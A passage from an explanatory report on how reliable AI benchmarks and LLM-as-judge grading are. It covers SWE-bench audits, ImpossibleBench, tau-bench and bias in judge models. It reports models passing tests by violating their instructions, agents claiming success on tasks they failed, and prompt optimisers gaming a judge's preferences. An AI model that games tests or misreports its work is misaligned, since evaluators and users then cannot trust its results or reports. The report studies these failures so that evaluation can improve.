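All of these audits check whether a patch does what the issue requested. A project's maintainers want more, including readable code that follows the project's conventions. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the difference in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, by five AI models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

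METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers would have accepted only 68 per cent of them, so their verdicts are also an unreliable label. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The models still scored about 24 points lower with maintainers than on the tests, and roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests weren't good enough to accept.

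Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the issue or because they broke other code, which makes them false passes by the benchmark's own standard. They rejected others for poor style, which the tests weren't designed to measure. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether the target is working code or code that a project would accept. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

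One of METR's results conflicts with the audits. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. This suggests overly strict tests are rare. But with only 27 tasks, the true share of tasks with a wrongly failed patch could be as high as 19 per cent, and maintainers who reject a third of the project's own patches will also reject some AI patches that work. Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests had the opposite bias.

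### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

SWE-bench is no more carelessly built than most benchmarks. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) assessed ten popular benchmarks in which a model completes a task by taking actions, and drew up a checklist based on two conditions. A benchmark has task validity if a model can complete the task when, and only when, it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if the grader passes every completed task and no others.

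Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The errors could be very large:

- In the airline section of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, 38 per cent of the tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The grader passes any agent that leaves the booking alone. An agent that did nothing at all scored 38 per cent, which beat an agent based on GPT-4o.
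- KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 points because its tests used too narrow a range of inputs.
- SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, allowed an agent to score 100 per cent without completing any of them.
- OSWorld, which tests how well models operate a computer, had the opposite problem. Websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 points.

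Running an agent that does nothing takes almost no effort, and would have exposed the fault in τ-bench before anyone published a score. Most of the checklist takes more work. For code, Zhu and colleagues recommend that people verify the tests and that developers measure how much of the program the tests exercise. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, removed an overestimate of 33 points. Zhu and colleagues also ask developers to report the effect of any flaws they can't fix, but for eight of the ten benchmarks, developers didn't acknowledge weaknesses in design or implementation.

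### When passing means breaking the specification

Audits of tests can show that a wrong solution would pass, but not how readily a model will produce one. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured this by altering the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the instructions, and telling models to follow the instructions when the two conflicted. A solution that follows the instructions therefore fails, so the ideal score is zero, and every pass means that the model violated the instructions to satisfy the tests.

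GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the altered SWE-bench tasks when the researchers had changed one expected result, and 54 per cent when they had added a test that contradicted an existing one. On self-contained programming problems with one changed result, it passed only 2.9 per cent. More capable models generally passed more of the altered tasks, although newer Claude models passed fewer than an older one.

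Small changes to the set-up made a big difference. On the self-contained problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92 per cent to 1 per cent. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, a similar change reduced it only from 66 to 54 per cent. Giving the model a way to stop and report a faulty task reduced it to 9 per cent, but the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

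These rates don't apply directly to SWE-bench scores, because the models in the experiment could see the tests and try again after failing. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, as SWE-bench does, the rate fell almost to zero, though the models also did worse on the original tasks. The higher rates are more relevant to developers who let a model see its tests while it works.

SWE-Bench Pro accidentally included a few impossible tasks. Dan and colleagues found 15 whose main fault was that the instructions and the tests contradicted each other. A model that passed one of these may have remembered the original fix, copied it or guessed what the test checked for, but it still earned a point. Evaluators who find such tasks could remove them from the score and keep them as a separate check, since a model that passes many of them is probably passing some other tasks the same way.

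## What happens when a language model supplies the labels?

Tests can check whether a program runs, but not whether a maintainer would find it readable or whether a letter clearly explains a library fine. Asking people to rate such things is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a language model as the judge.

### From prompt to score

The judge model receives a prompt containing the original task, the output to be graded and usually a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as correctness and clarity. Some prompts also include an instruction to work out its own answer before grading the output.

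Some judges grade one output at a time. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) gives an example based on SWE-bench, in which the judge receives the project's name, the issue and the patch, then labels the issue resolved or not resolved and gives a probability. Other judges compare two outputs. In Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests from chatbot users, the judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's and picks one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

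A program then extracts the verdict from the judge's reply. Judges sometimes reply in the wrong format, so the developer has to decide what to record in those cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that recorded 3 out of 5 whenever it couldn't read a reply. An automatic optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, which made the replies unreadable. The resulting 3s were closer to the human ratings than the working judge's scores had been, with an average error of 0.92 points instead of 0.96, so the system adopted the broken prompt.

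The last step combines the verdicts into a score. For single outputs, this is usually a pass rate or an average. For pairs, it may be the share of comparisons that a model wins, or an Elo rating, a single number calculated from each model's wins and losses using a method from chess.

### Why judges spread

Language models are cheap to use as judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists the April 2026 price of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as $2 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input. At that price, having the model read 10,000 letters would cost about $20, if each letter and its instructions came to 1,000 tokens.

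Early evidence also suggested that language models were about as good at judging answers as people. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and others introduced MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and had both people and GPT-4 choose the better of two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with the people in more than 80 per cent of comparisons, about as often as the people agreed with each other. Zheng and others also warned that model judges could favour an answer because of its position, its length or the model that wrote it.

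Newer models have long since superseded GPT-4, but the agreement figure has barely changed. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, from small open models to some of the strongest then available, and each agreed with the human raters in 79 to 85 per cent of comparisons. This agreement is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, as the next section explains.

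### Position

To measure position bias, researchers show a judge every pair of answers twice, in both orders. An unbiased judge picks the same answer each time, so the first position wins half of the comparisons. Norman and colleagues found that the first position's share of wins differed from one half by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Ignoring ties, a difference of 19.2 points means the order of the answers decided at least 38 per cent of the pairs, because a consistent verdict gives each position one win.

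Repeating the same question doesn't reveal position bias, because a biased model can make the same error each time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had two of the highest position biases in the study, yet their test-retest reliability was above 0.95.

Position bias also varies with the material being judged. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest position bias of 4.1 points on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on SummEval, a collection of news summaries, and found 908 pairs on which swapping the order affected its verdict. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs and a much weaker preference for the second summary. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 78.7 per cent of the pairs in one dataset of long outputs. Judges may choose by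 position when they can't tell which output is better, in which case the bias would be worst when the outputs are close in quality.

The usual remedy for position bias is to have the model judge each pair of answers in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. This doubles the number of model calls. It removes the bias but doesn't improve the model's judgements, since a tie only means that the verdict changed with the order.

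Judges that grade one output at a time can be similarly biased by the order in which the rubric lists the possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that varying this order evened out the bias, but brought scores closer to human ratings only for judges that had been strongly biased.

### AlpacaEval's length correction

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. Its score is the share of comparisons that the model wins, and developers could raise it by making their models more long-winded. In 2024, Yann Dubois and others introduced a correction. They fitted a statistical model to the judge's verdicts, which in simplified form is

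$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{P(\text{loss})} = \text{model} + \text{length difference} + \text{difficulty of the instruction}.$$

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" sets the length term in its regression to zero and recalculates the win rate, which estimates how often the model would have won if both answers had been equally long. The correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

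The formula can only remove a bias that has its own term. Suppose a model wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, which is 0.405 on the formula's scale. If 0.3 of this comes from longer answers, removing it leaves 0.105, or a win rate of 53 per cent. Suppose another 0.2 comes from the judge favouring models made by its own developer. The formula has no term for this, so it counts the 0.2 as part of the model's quality. Removing that 0.2 as well would reduce the win rate to 48 per cent, and the model would lose to the baseline.

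Correcting scores for length can remove credit that a fuller answer deserves. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the preferred answers tended to be the longer ones in one dataset and the shorter ones in another.

Newer judges may be less easily swayed by length. For all 21 judges in the 2026 study by Norman and colleagues, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. However, this result comes from a single benchmark and rubric. A judge could also favour long answers and still show no correlation if the longer answers happened to be worse. The study didn't test answers from models optimised to score well with these judges, which is when a small remaining bias would matter most.

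*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that language-model judges' ratings of how verbose a text was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A judge told to penalise verbosity might therefore penalise a long letter even if every sentence in it was useful.

Researchers have obtained high scores from language-model judges with answers that had no relevant content, which is a more basic failure than a bias towards long answers.

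### Judges that grade their own work

A language model acting as a judge is especially likely to miss mistakes in an answer it wrote itself. But it may also rank its own answer first because that answer is the best.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared how language-model judges ranked their own answers with how outside judges ranked the same answers. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the outside judges did, and seven still did so without a rubric. Judges also favoured other answers from their own model family by about the same amount. Hiding which model wrote each answer did not reduce the bias, which was slightly smaller when the judges could see the names.

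Other researchers doubt that much of this self-preference is favouritism. If a judge can't tell which of two answers is right, it will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter test, which measures how much more often a judge favours its own wrong answers than the wrong answers of an equally capable model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites work by Roytburg and others that attributes roughly 90 per cent of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

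If that estimate is right, self-preference distorts rankings less than the raw figures suggest, because an uncertain judge also passes other models' mistakes. The scores are still no more accurate, since those mistakes count as passes. The medical study can't settle the question because it compared judges with each other, not with verified answers.

Developers often try to avoid self-preference by using a judge from another company. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that leading judges from different companies often make the same errors, which limits the benefit of switching.

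### JudgeBench

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges can recognise a correct answer. They took hard questions with known answers in academic subjects, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Since the same model wrote both, a judge couldn't choose by recognising an author or a style. Judges saw each of the benchmark's 350 pairs in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as wrong.

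GPT-4o scored 50.9 per cent with a simple prompt and 56.6 per cent when prompted to write its own answer first. With the second prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3 per cent, and the best judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, scored 80.9 per cent.

Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as barely better than random guessing, but their 50 per cent baseline applies only to a judge that keeps the same guess when the order of the answers changes. A judge that tossed a coin each time would be right in both orders for only a quarter of the pairs, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero. GPT-4o therefore did better than coin tossing, although not nearly well enough to supply labels for questions like these.

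Checking an answer was about as hard as producing one. GPT-4o answered 54.6 per cent of the questions correctly, close to its accuracy as a judge. The comparison varied by subject, however. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88 per cent of the programming problems but picked the correct program in only 64 per cent of the pairs, while GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at solving it. A judge without an answer key is therefore likely to be least reliable on questions it couldn't answer itself, and new benchmarks usually contain many such questions.

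Judges have improved greatly since then. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct answer in 96.4 per cent of JudgeBench's pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 95.6 per cent. These tests used one verdict per pair, which is more lenient. GPT-4o scored 66.7 per cent under the same rule, about 30 points behind the best judges of early 2026.

This doesn't mean that they are right 96 per cent of the time in ordinary use. The pairs are public, so some judges may have been trained on them, and the wrong answers all came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Tan and colleagues also built a set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell to 44.8 per cent on that set, while GPT-4o's fell only slightly, to 53.9. A judge that easily spots GPT-4o's mistakes may similarly miss many made by a model as capable as itself, and those are the mistakes developers of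 new models need judges to catch.

### How much of a verdict comes from the rubric?

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge's score measures what its rubric describes. The test used Arena-Hard Auto and a rubric with five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Four judges compared answers on each criterion and gave an overall verdict, and the researchers measured how much of the variation in the verdicts the five ratings could explain.

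| Judge | Share of variation left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

These figures probably overstate how far the judges ignored the rubric. The judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion should matter for the subject. A judge that gave more weight to correctness in an arithmetic problem and to style in a letter would be following those instructions, but a single formula for all subjects couldn't predict its verdicts. The judges are also old models, and most are small. Even so, DeepSeek-R1-32B's five ratings gave little indication of which answer it had chosen.

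The ratings for most of the criteria had correlations above 0.93 with each other. A benchmark that reports separate scores for correctness and style may therefore be reporting much the same general impression twice.

Feuer and colleagues also criticise Elo ratings for hiding this uncertainty. After they converted the verdicts into ratings, the criteria appeared to explain the ratings almost completely. A ranking averaged over hundreds of questions can be sound even if individual verdicts are erratic. But it may also reflect a consistent preference that isn't in the rubric, and a reader who sees only one number per model can't detect this.

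Cao and colleagues suggest where such preferences come from. They had 21 judges compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 individual qualities. Even when two judges chose different overall winners, they agreed on 86 per cent of the comparisons of individual qualities. For instance, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout plans was better, although all 19 rated the same plan as more specific.

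The judges differed in how much weight they gave to each quality. Google's Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy more than correctness, so it might well prefer the warm library letter with the wrong fine. Listing correctness in a rubric doesn't fix this, because the judge's own weighting still applies. Cao and colleagues instead calculated new weights from reference labels and applied them to the judges' separate comparisons on each quality. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent, and all 21 judges improved.

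Better weights can't correct a judge that is wrong about the facts. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed only 64 per cent of the time on which answer was more factually accurate.

### Confident reports of failed work

Language-model judges increasingly grade agents, which can fail at a task and still write a convincing report of success. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges accept such reports. It used records from τ-bench, where a program checks the final state of the customer database. In one record, the booking system reported that the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking was successful.

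The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. With a generic rubric, it wrongly passed 9 of 52 failed runs (17 per cent). Quinn and colleagues then had a model rewrite the rubric repeatedly, using runs with known outcomes to correct its mistakes. With the new rubric, the judge passed 6 of the 52. That is a third fewer, not roughly half as they describe it, and a difference of three runs could easily be chance. In a second test, on a simulated shopping site, the judge passed 23 of 47 failed runs with the generic rubric and 22 with the new one.

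A benchmark score depends on both the judge's false-pass rate and its false-fail rate. Quinn and colleagues argue that false passes matter most because they put broken agents into service, while a false fail only leads to another attempt. That is reasonable when deciding whether to trust a single run. On τ-bench, the judge recognised only 2 of the 10 successful runs with either rubric. Its errors multiply a true gap between two agents by 1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate, which is 0.03 with the generic rubric and 0.08 with the new one. A true gap of 30 points would therefore appear as 1 or 3 points. A judge that failed every run would have been more accurate than either version, at 84 per cent, but useless for comparing agents.

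Ten successful runs are too few for a precise estimate. The judge may also have been right to reject a few of them, because τ-bench's own grader passes agents that do nothing on its impossible tasks, as Zhu and colleagues had shown.

### When the judge is part of the system

Researchers who study search engines have looked most closely at what happens when developers build a judge into the systems it grades. Their labels, called relevance judgements, record whether a document answers a query. People traditionally made these labels, most prominently for TREC, a long-running series of evaluations organised by NIST, but language models can now make them almost instantly.

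Ian Soboroff of NIST objects that using a language model's labels as ground truth makes that model "a ceiling on performance". If a search engine finds a relevant document that the model wrongly labelled irrelevant, the evaluation penalises the search engine for a correct result.

Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz raised a further objection in 2024, which Dietz, Zendel and colleagues developed in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025). Researchers first show that a judge agrees with people about today's search engines. Builders then use the same judge to improve their engines, for example by re-ranking the results before the user sees them. Once many engines do this, an engine's place on the leaderboard increasingly depends on how well it agrees with the judge, whether or not people would find its results useful. The earlier validation no longer applies, but nothing on the leaderboard shows this.

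Dietz and colleagues tested a judge called Umbrela on 60 systems from a 2024 TREC competition. They compared its ranking of the systems with the human one using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the original systems, tau was 0.84, so the two rankings disagreed on about 8 per cent of pairs. The researchers then re-ranked every system's results with Umbrela's labels and scored the systems again. Tau fell to 0.63, with disagreement on 18 per cent of pairs. Among the top 20 systems it was 0.44, which implies disagreement on 28 per cent.

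The scores were also far too high. Twelve of the re-ranked systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

This is close to a worst case, because the experiment re-ranked the results with the same labels it used for scoring, whereas a builder would normally have access only to a similar judge. Circularity explains the inflated scores, but it may not explain the whole fall in tau, because re-ranking also made the systems more alike, which would make them harder for any judge to put in order. In the original competition, a system with a built-in judge showed a milder form of the effect, scoring 0.81 when Umbrela judged it and 0.63 when people did.

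The case for automatic labels is still strong in some respects. Shivani Upadhyay and others found that Umbrela's labels ranked the systems submitted to the 2024 competition much as human labels did, and Dietz and colleagues confirmed this. Human labels can penalise new approaches too. People can't label every document and usually check only those that the competing systems ranked highly, so a later search engine may get no credit for finding different ones. Builders also have good reason to use judges, because re-ranking with Umbrela improved results as measured by the human labels.

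None of this answers the circularity objection. People who raise it accept that the judge worked on the 2024 systems and that re-ranking helps, but they dispute whether the 2024 validation will apply to later systems. The experiment suggests that it won't if those systems contain the judge. Canva, a design software company, compromises by using a language model to generate search tests, discarding changes that do badly on them and trying the rest on real users. Its search system contained no language model, and a misleading test score couldn't by itself get a change adopted.

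*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that using several judges or varying their prompts won't solve the problem for long, because builders can put any part of the evaluator into their own systems. It recommends comparing the judge with new human labels in every evaluation round, using the systems submitted in that round. The human labelers must also work independently. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first often went along with it even when it was wrong.

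The same loop can occur within one company. Wahi ran a system that automatically rewrote an agent's prompt to earn better verdicts from a judge. The system found that the judge favoured certain terms and added an instruction to the prompt to include them in every explanation. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23 to 80 per cent, but the agent was no better at finding problems in the documents.

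### Fifteen human labels out of 54

A comparison with human labels is an outside check only if people made the labels. Wahi is unusually open about this. In one of the paper's benchmarks, a judge rates the quality of code in 54 directories from 1 to 5. Senior engineers rated 15 directories and settled their disagreements by discussion. Wahi then tuned a language model until its ratings were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to label the other 39.

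Wahi acknowledges that this is the practice the paper argues against, and explains that the alternative was no benchmark. Yet later sections describe all 54 directories as "expert-labeled". A reader who started there would assume engineers had rated every one.

The judge's ratings exactly matched the human labels for 12 of the 15 directories used to tune it (80 per cent). They matched the model's labels for only 16 of the other 39 (41 per cent), which brought the rate for all 54 down to 51.9 per cent. Wahi concludes that the judge had been tuned too closely to the first 15. That is plausible, but the model that labelled the other 39 had been tuned on the same few examples and could have the same fault, so some of the 23 mismatches may be the labelling model's errors rather than the judge's.

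Wahi's most successful change was to make the judge write its reasons before giving a rating, which raised the number of exact matches from 23 to 28 of the 54. All five additional matches could be among the 39 directories that the model labelled. If so, the change brought the judge closer to another model and possibly no closer to the engineers.

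## Does agreement with people show that a judge is valid?

Even if engineers had rated all 54 of Wahi's directories, a judge that agreed with them might not have measured code quality. People sometimes disagree with each other too, so developers usually conclude that a judge can replace human raters if it agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench.

This reasoning is sound when everyone's mistakes are independent. Suppose each person gives the right verdict on 80 per cent of pass-or-fail items. Two people then agree on 68 per cent, because both are right on 64 per cent and both are wrong on 4 per cent. A judge that agrees with people 68 per cent of the time must also be right on 80 per cent. But a judge that tends to make the same mistakes as people can reach 68 per cent agreement with lower accuracy.

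### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the usual defence into a statistical test. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher then leaves out one person at a time and checks, item by item, whether the judge or the left-out person better matches the remaining people. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the left-out person, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats that person if the data show, with statistical confidence, that

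$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people, after a correction for running several comparisons.

For example, suppose the judge and one rater tie on 84 of 100 library letters, and each does better on eight of the rest. Each then does at least as well as the other on 92 per cent of the letters. With an allowance of 10 points, the judge counts as beating this rater, because a judge that was really 10 points worse would do this well less than 1 per cent of the time.

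Calderon and colleagues tried six language models with four ways of prompting them, and at least one combination passed on nine of ten datasets. They designed the test for tasks without trusted labels, so the remaining raters' opinions stand in for the correct answer. This is a problem when most raters make the same mistake. Suppose a fluent library letter states the wrong fine. Two of three raters never check the sum, and neither does the judge, so only the third rater fails the letter. When the test compares her and the judge with the other two raters, the judge agrees with both and she agrees with neither, so the judge scores higher than the only rater who was right.

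The test also requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's, and measures how much agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. For example, if the people's agreement is 0.6 on a scale similar to kappa's, their disagreement is 0.4, so agreement with the judge included must stay above 0.56.

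Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35 per cent), or 95 (47 per cent) when each used its best prompting method. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task, so passing on one task is weak evidence that the judge will work on another.

The rule is also easier to satisfy when people agree less. A judge that guesses at random, in the same proportions as the human labels, reduces agreement to about a third of its original level, because only one of the three pairs of labels still comes from two people. If human agreement is below about 0.13, even this loss is within the allowance. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a judge can preserve agreement only if people agree to some extent already.

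### Matching the labels without assessing quality

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well simple predictors could match the labels in five public datasets that researchers use to validate judges. The predictors used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, and did not assess the answers' quality. Four of the datasets ask which of two answers is better, so guessing would match half of the labels. The predictors matched 54.7 per cent on RM-Bench, 62.4 per cent on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4 per cent on MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. On the fifth, HelpSteer2, which has ratings of single answers, they did little better than chance.

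These results make a judge's agreement figure less impressive. On MT-Bench, an agreement of 80 per cent, which is within the range Norman and colleagues measured, is 30 points better than guessing but only about 13 points better than a predictor that uses only surface features. The comparison is rough because the two studies may not have used the same pairs.

Chen and colleagues suggest reporting this margin for the dataset itself, as the agreement that people reach minus the agreement that the best surface predictor reaches. If the difference is close to zero, even very high agreement does not show whether a judge can recognise quality. In their extreme example, the labels were based on how a program had generated the texts, and nobody had read the texts to label them. The surface predictors matched 99.6 per cent of those labels.

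Removing one shortcut from a benchmark can create another. RewardBench was meant to prevent judges from succeeding by choosing the longer answer, but in the released dataset the shorter answer is right 59.7 per cent of the time. RM-Bench did better by presenting each pair of answers in several styles.

Surface features can also be legitimate evidence of quality. People may prefer a longer answer because it is more complete, and Chen and colleagues can't say how much of the MT-Bench result this explains. The predictors had also learned patterns specific to each dataset. In the only two cases where the researchers could test a predictor on a different dataset, chance-corrected agreement was just 0.16 and 0.11. A judge that has never trained on MT-Bench's votes may not have learned the same patterns. The results therefore show only that agreement with the labels can't rule out reliance on these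 shortcuts, not that judges rely on them.

### Reliable judges that miss real changes

Chen and colleagues propose testing judges with two kinds of edit. Invariance is how often a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that shouldn't affect it, such as a new greeting in a library letter. Sensitivity is how often the judge changes its verdict after an edit that should affect it, such as replacing the correct fine in the letter with a wrong one.

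A judge that passes every letter has perfect invariance but no sensitivity, and the opposite is true of one that reverses its verdict after any edit. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination in between is also possible by constructing a judge that changes its verdict at random, at one chosen rate for harmless edits and another for important ones. Neither quality therefore limits the other. Chen and colleagues describe this as reliability and validity placing no bound on each other, although by their own definition a valid judge needs both invariance and sensitivity.

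To see how real judges behave, they used edits to scientific claims. A sentence might say that a method may improve performance in one river basin. One kind of edit widens the claim to all basins, and another strengthens it to say that the method substantially and consistently improves performance. Three people checked whether each edit made the sentence claim more than the evidence supported.

The researchers set each of seven judges to keep its verdict after at least 90 per cent of harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5 per cent of harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9 per cent of important ones. They detected 38 per cent of the edits that widened a claim, 26 per cent of those that strengthened one, and only 21 per cent of those that removed a hedge such as "may". The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56 per cent of the important edits. All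 seven were relatively small or cheap models, so the strongest current models might do much better, but testing only whether judges ignore harmless edits wouldn't show whether they do.

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, reached a similar conclusion with simpler tests. Dark current is the signal that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. Their clone test gives the judge two identical answers, and the judge should declare a tie. Their utility test gives it two different answers, and it should choose the one that the benchmark labels as better.

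When two judges from the Qwen family compared identical copies of an answer on 102 items from RewardBench 2, they never preferred one copy to the other. When the answers differed, they chose the better one 82 and 87 per cent of the time with neutral instructions, but 59 and 79 per cent with stricter ones. The first judge declared one tie in 204 comparisons of different answers with the neutral instructions and 67 with the strict ones. Comparing identical copies can't detect this problem, because a judge that calls everything a tie passes the test.

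The utility test can be no better than the benchmark's labels, and predictors that use only surface features can match many of the labels in RewardBench 2. Usami and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing pairs of responses with similar lengths.

### Replacing the judge

If a developer validates a judge and later replaces it with a newer model, the benchmark scores can change even though the outputs are the same. The library judge wrongly fails 6 per cent of correct letters and wrongly passes 20 per cent of incorrect ones. If a better judge with rates of 3 and 5 per cent replaces it, the score of a model that gets 30 per cent of its letters right falls from 42.2 to 32.6 per cent. Anyone who compared the two scores without knowing that the judge had changed would think the model had become much worse.

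The new judge may not be better, either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges on four datasets with existing labels. Replacing the smallest Qwen3 judge they tested (1.7 billion parameters) with the largest (32 billion) had very different effects:

| Dataset | Smallest judge | Largest judge |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, deliberately misleading pairs | 46% | 68% |
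| Chatbot Arena, users' votes | 63% | 69% |
| PandaLM, general pairs | 78% | 77% |
| Judge's Verdict, technical questions | 60% | 53% |

The two declines could be due to chance. Moving from one MiniMax release to the next made no reliable difference on any dataset, and no judge was best on all four. Developers therefore can't assume that a larger or newer judge will agree better with people on their task.

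Yang and colleagues measured agreement with fixed labels, not how a new judge would change the ranking of models. A developer could find out by having the old and new judges score the same past outputs and carefully checking a sample of their disagreements.

The software around a judge can also change the result. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points. But their program recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it couldn't read a judge's opening verdict, and it didn't save the original replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate. They recommend keeping every reply and reporting how many the program failed to read.

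### When an average hides the hard cases

Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026), in *SciIntBench*, checked their model judges against people and published the results for each type of prompt. Their benchmark tests whether models refuse to help with research misconduct, such as inventing data. It has 270 scenarios, each in five versions. Four ask for help with misconduct, from most overt to most covert, and the fifth makes a legitimate request. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each of 21,600 responses from 16 models complied or refused.

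Three people independently labelled a sample of 1,000 responses, 200 for each version. Against their majority verdict, kappa was 0.857 for GPT-5.5 and 0.868 for Claude. The people's agreement with each other was 0.878, so both judges seem to pass the usual comparison. The results for GPT-5.5 look different when separated by version:

| Version of the prompt | Agreement among people (kappa) | GPT-5.5 and majority (kappa) | GPT-5.5 and majority (raw agreement) |
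|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 0.618 | 0.616 | 87.5% |
| Overt | 0.898 | 0.858 | 93.0% |
| Covert | 0.657 | 0.545 | 77.7% |
| Most covert | 0.898 | 0.910 | 96.5% |
| Legitimate | 0.839 | 0.870 | 99.0% |

On covert prompts, GPT-5.5 disagreed with the majority on more than a fifth of the responses, and its kappa was clearly lower than the human raters'. Claude's kappa was lower still, at 0.527, excluding 13 covert responses for which it gave no usable verdict.

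Agreement didn't fall steadily as the prompts became more covert, probably because they asked for different kinds of help. The overt and most covert versions ask for a finished product, such as a table row with results for training that never happened, and it is easy to see whether the model supplied one. The other two misconduct versions often ask for advice, for instance on writing up an unfinished experiment so that it doesn't weaken the paper. A response can give some of that advice and warn against the rest, which makes it harder to classify.

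The way the benchmark labels responses to legitimate requests also inflates the overall kappa. These responses are either "helpful compliance" or "false refusal", and the judges receive separate instructions for them, so they can't confuse these labels with the misconduct labels. The extra labels reduce the agreement expected by chance, which raises kappa. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 36 per cent, whereas two labels used about equally often would give 50 per cent. Using only the four misconduct versions, GPT-5.5's kappa would be roughly 0.77.

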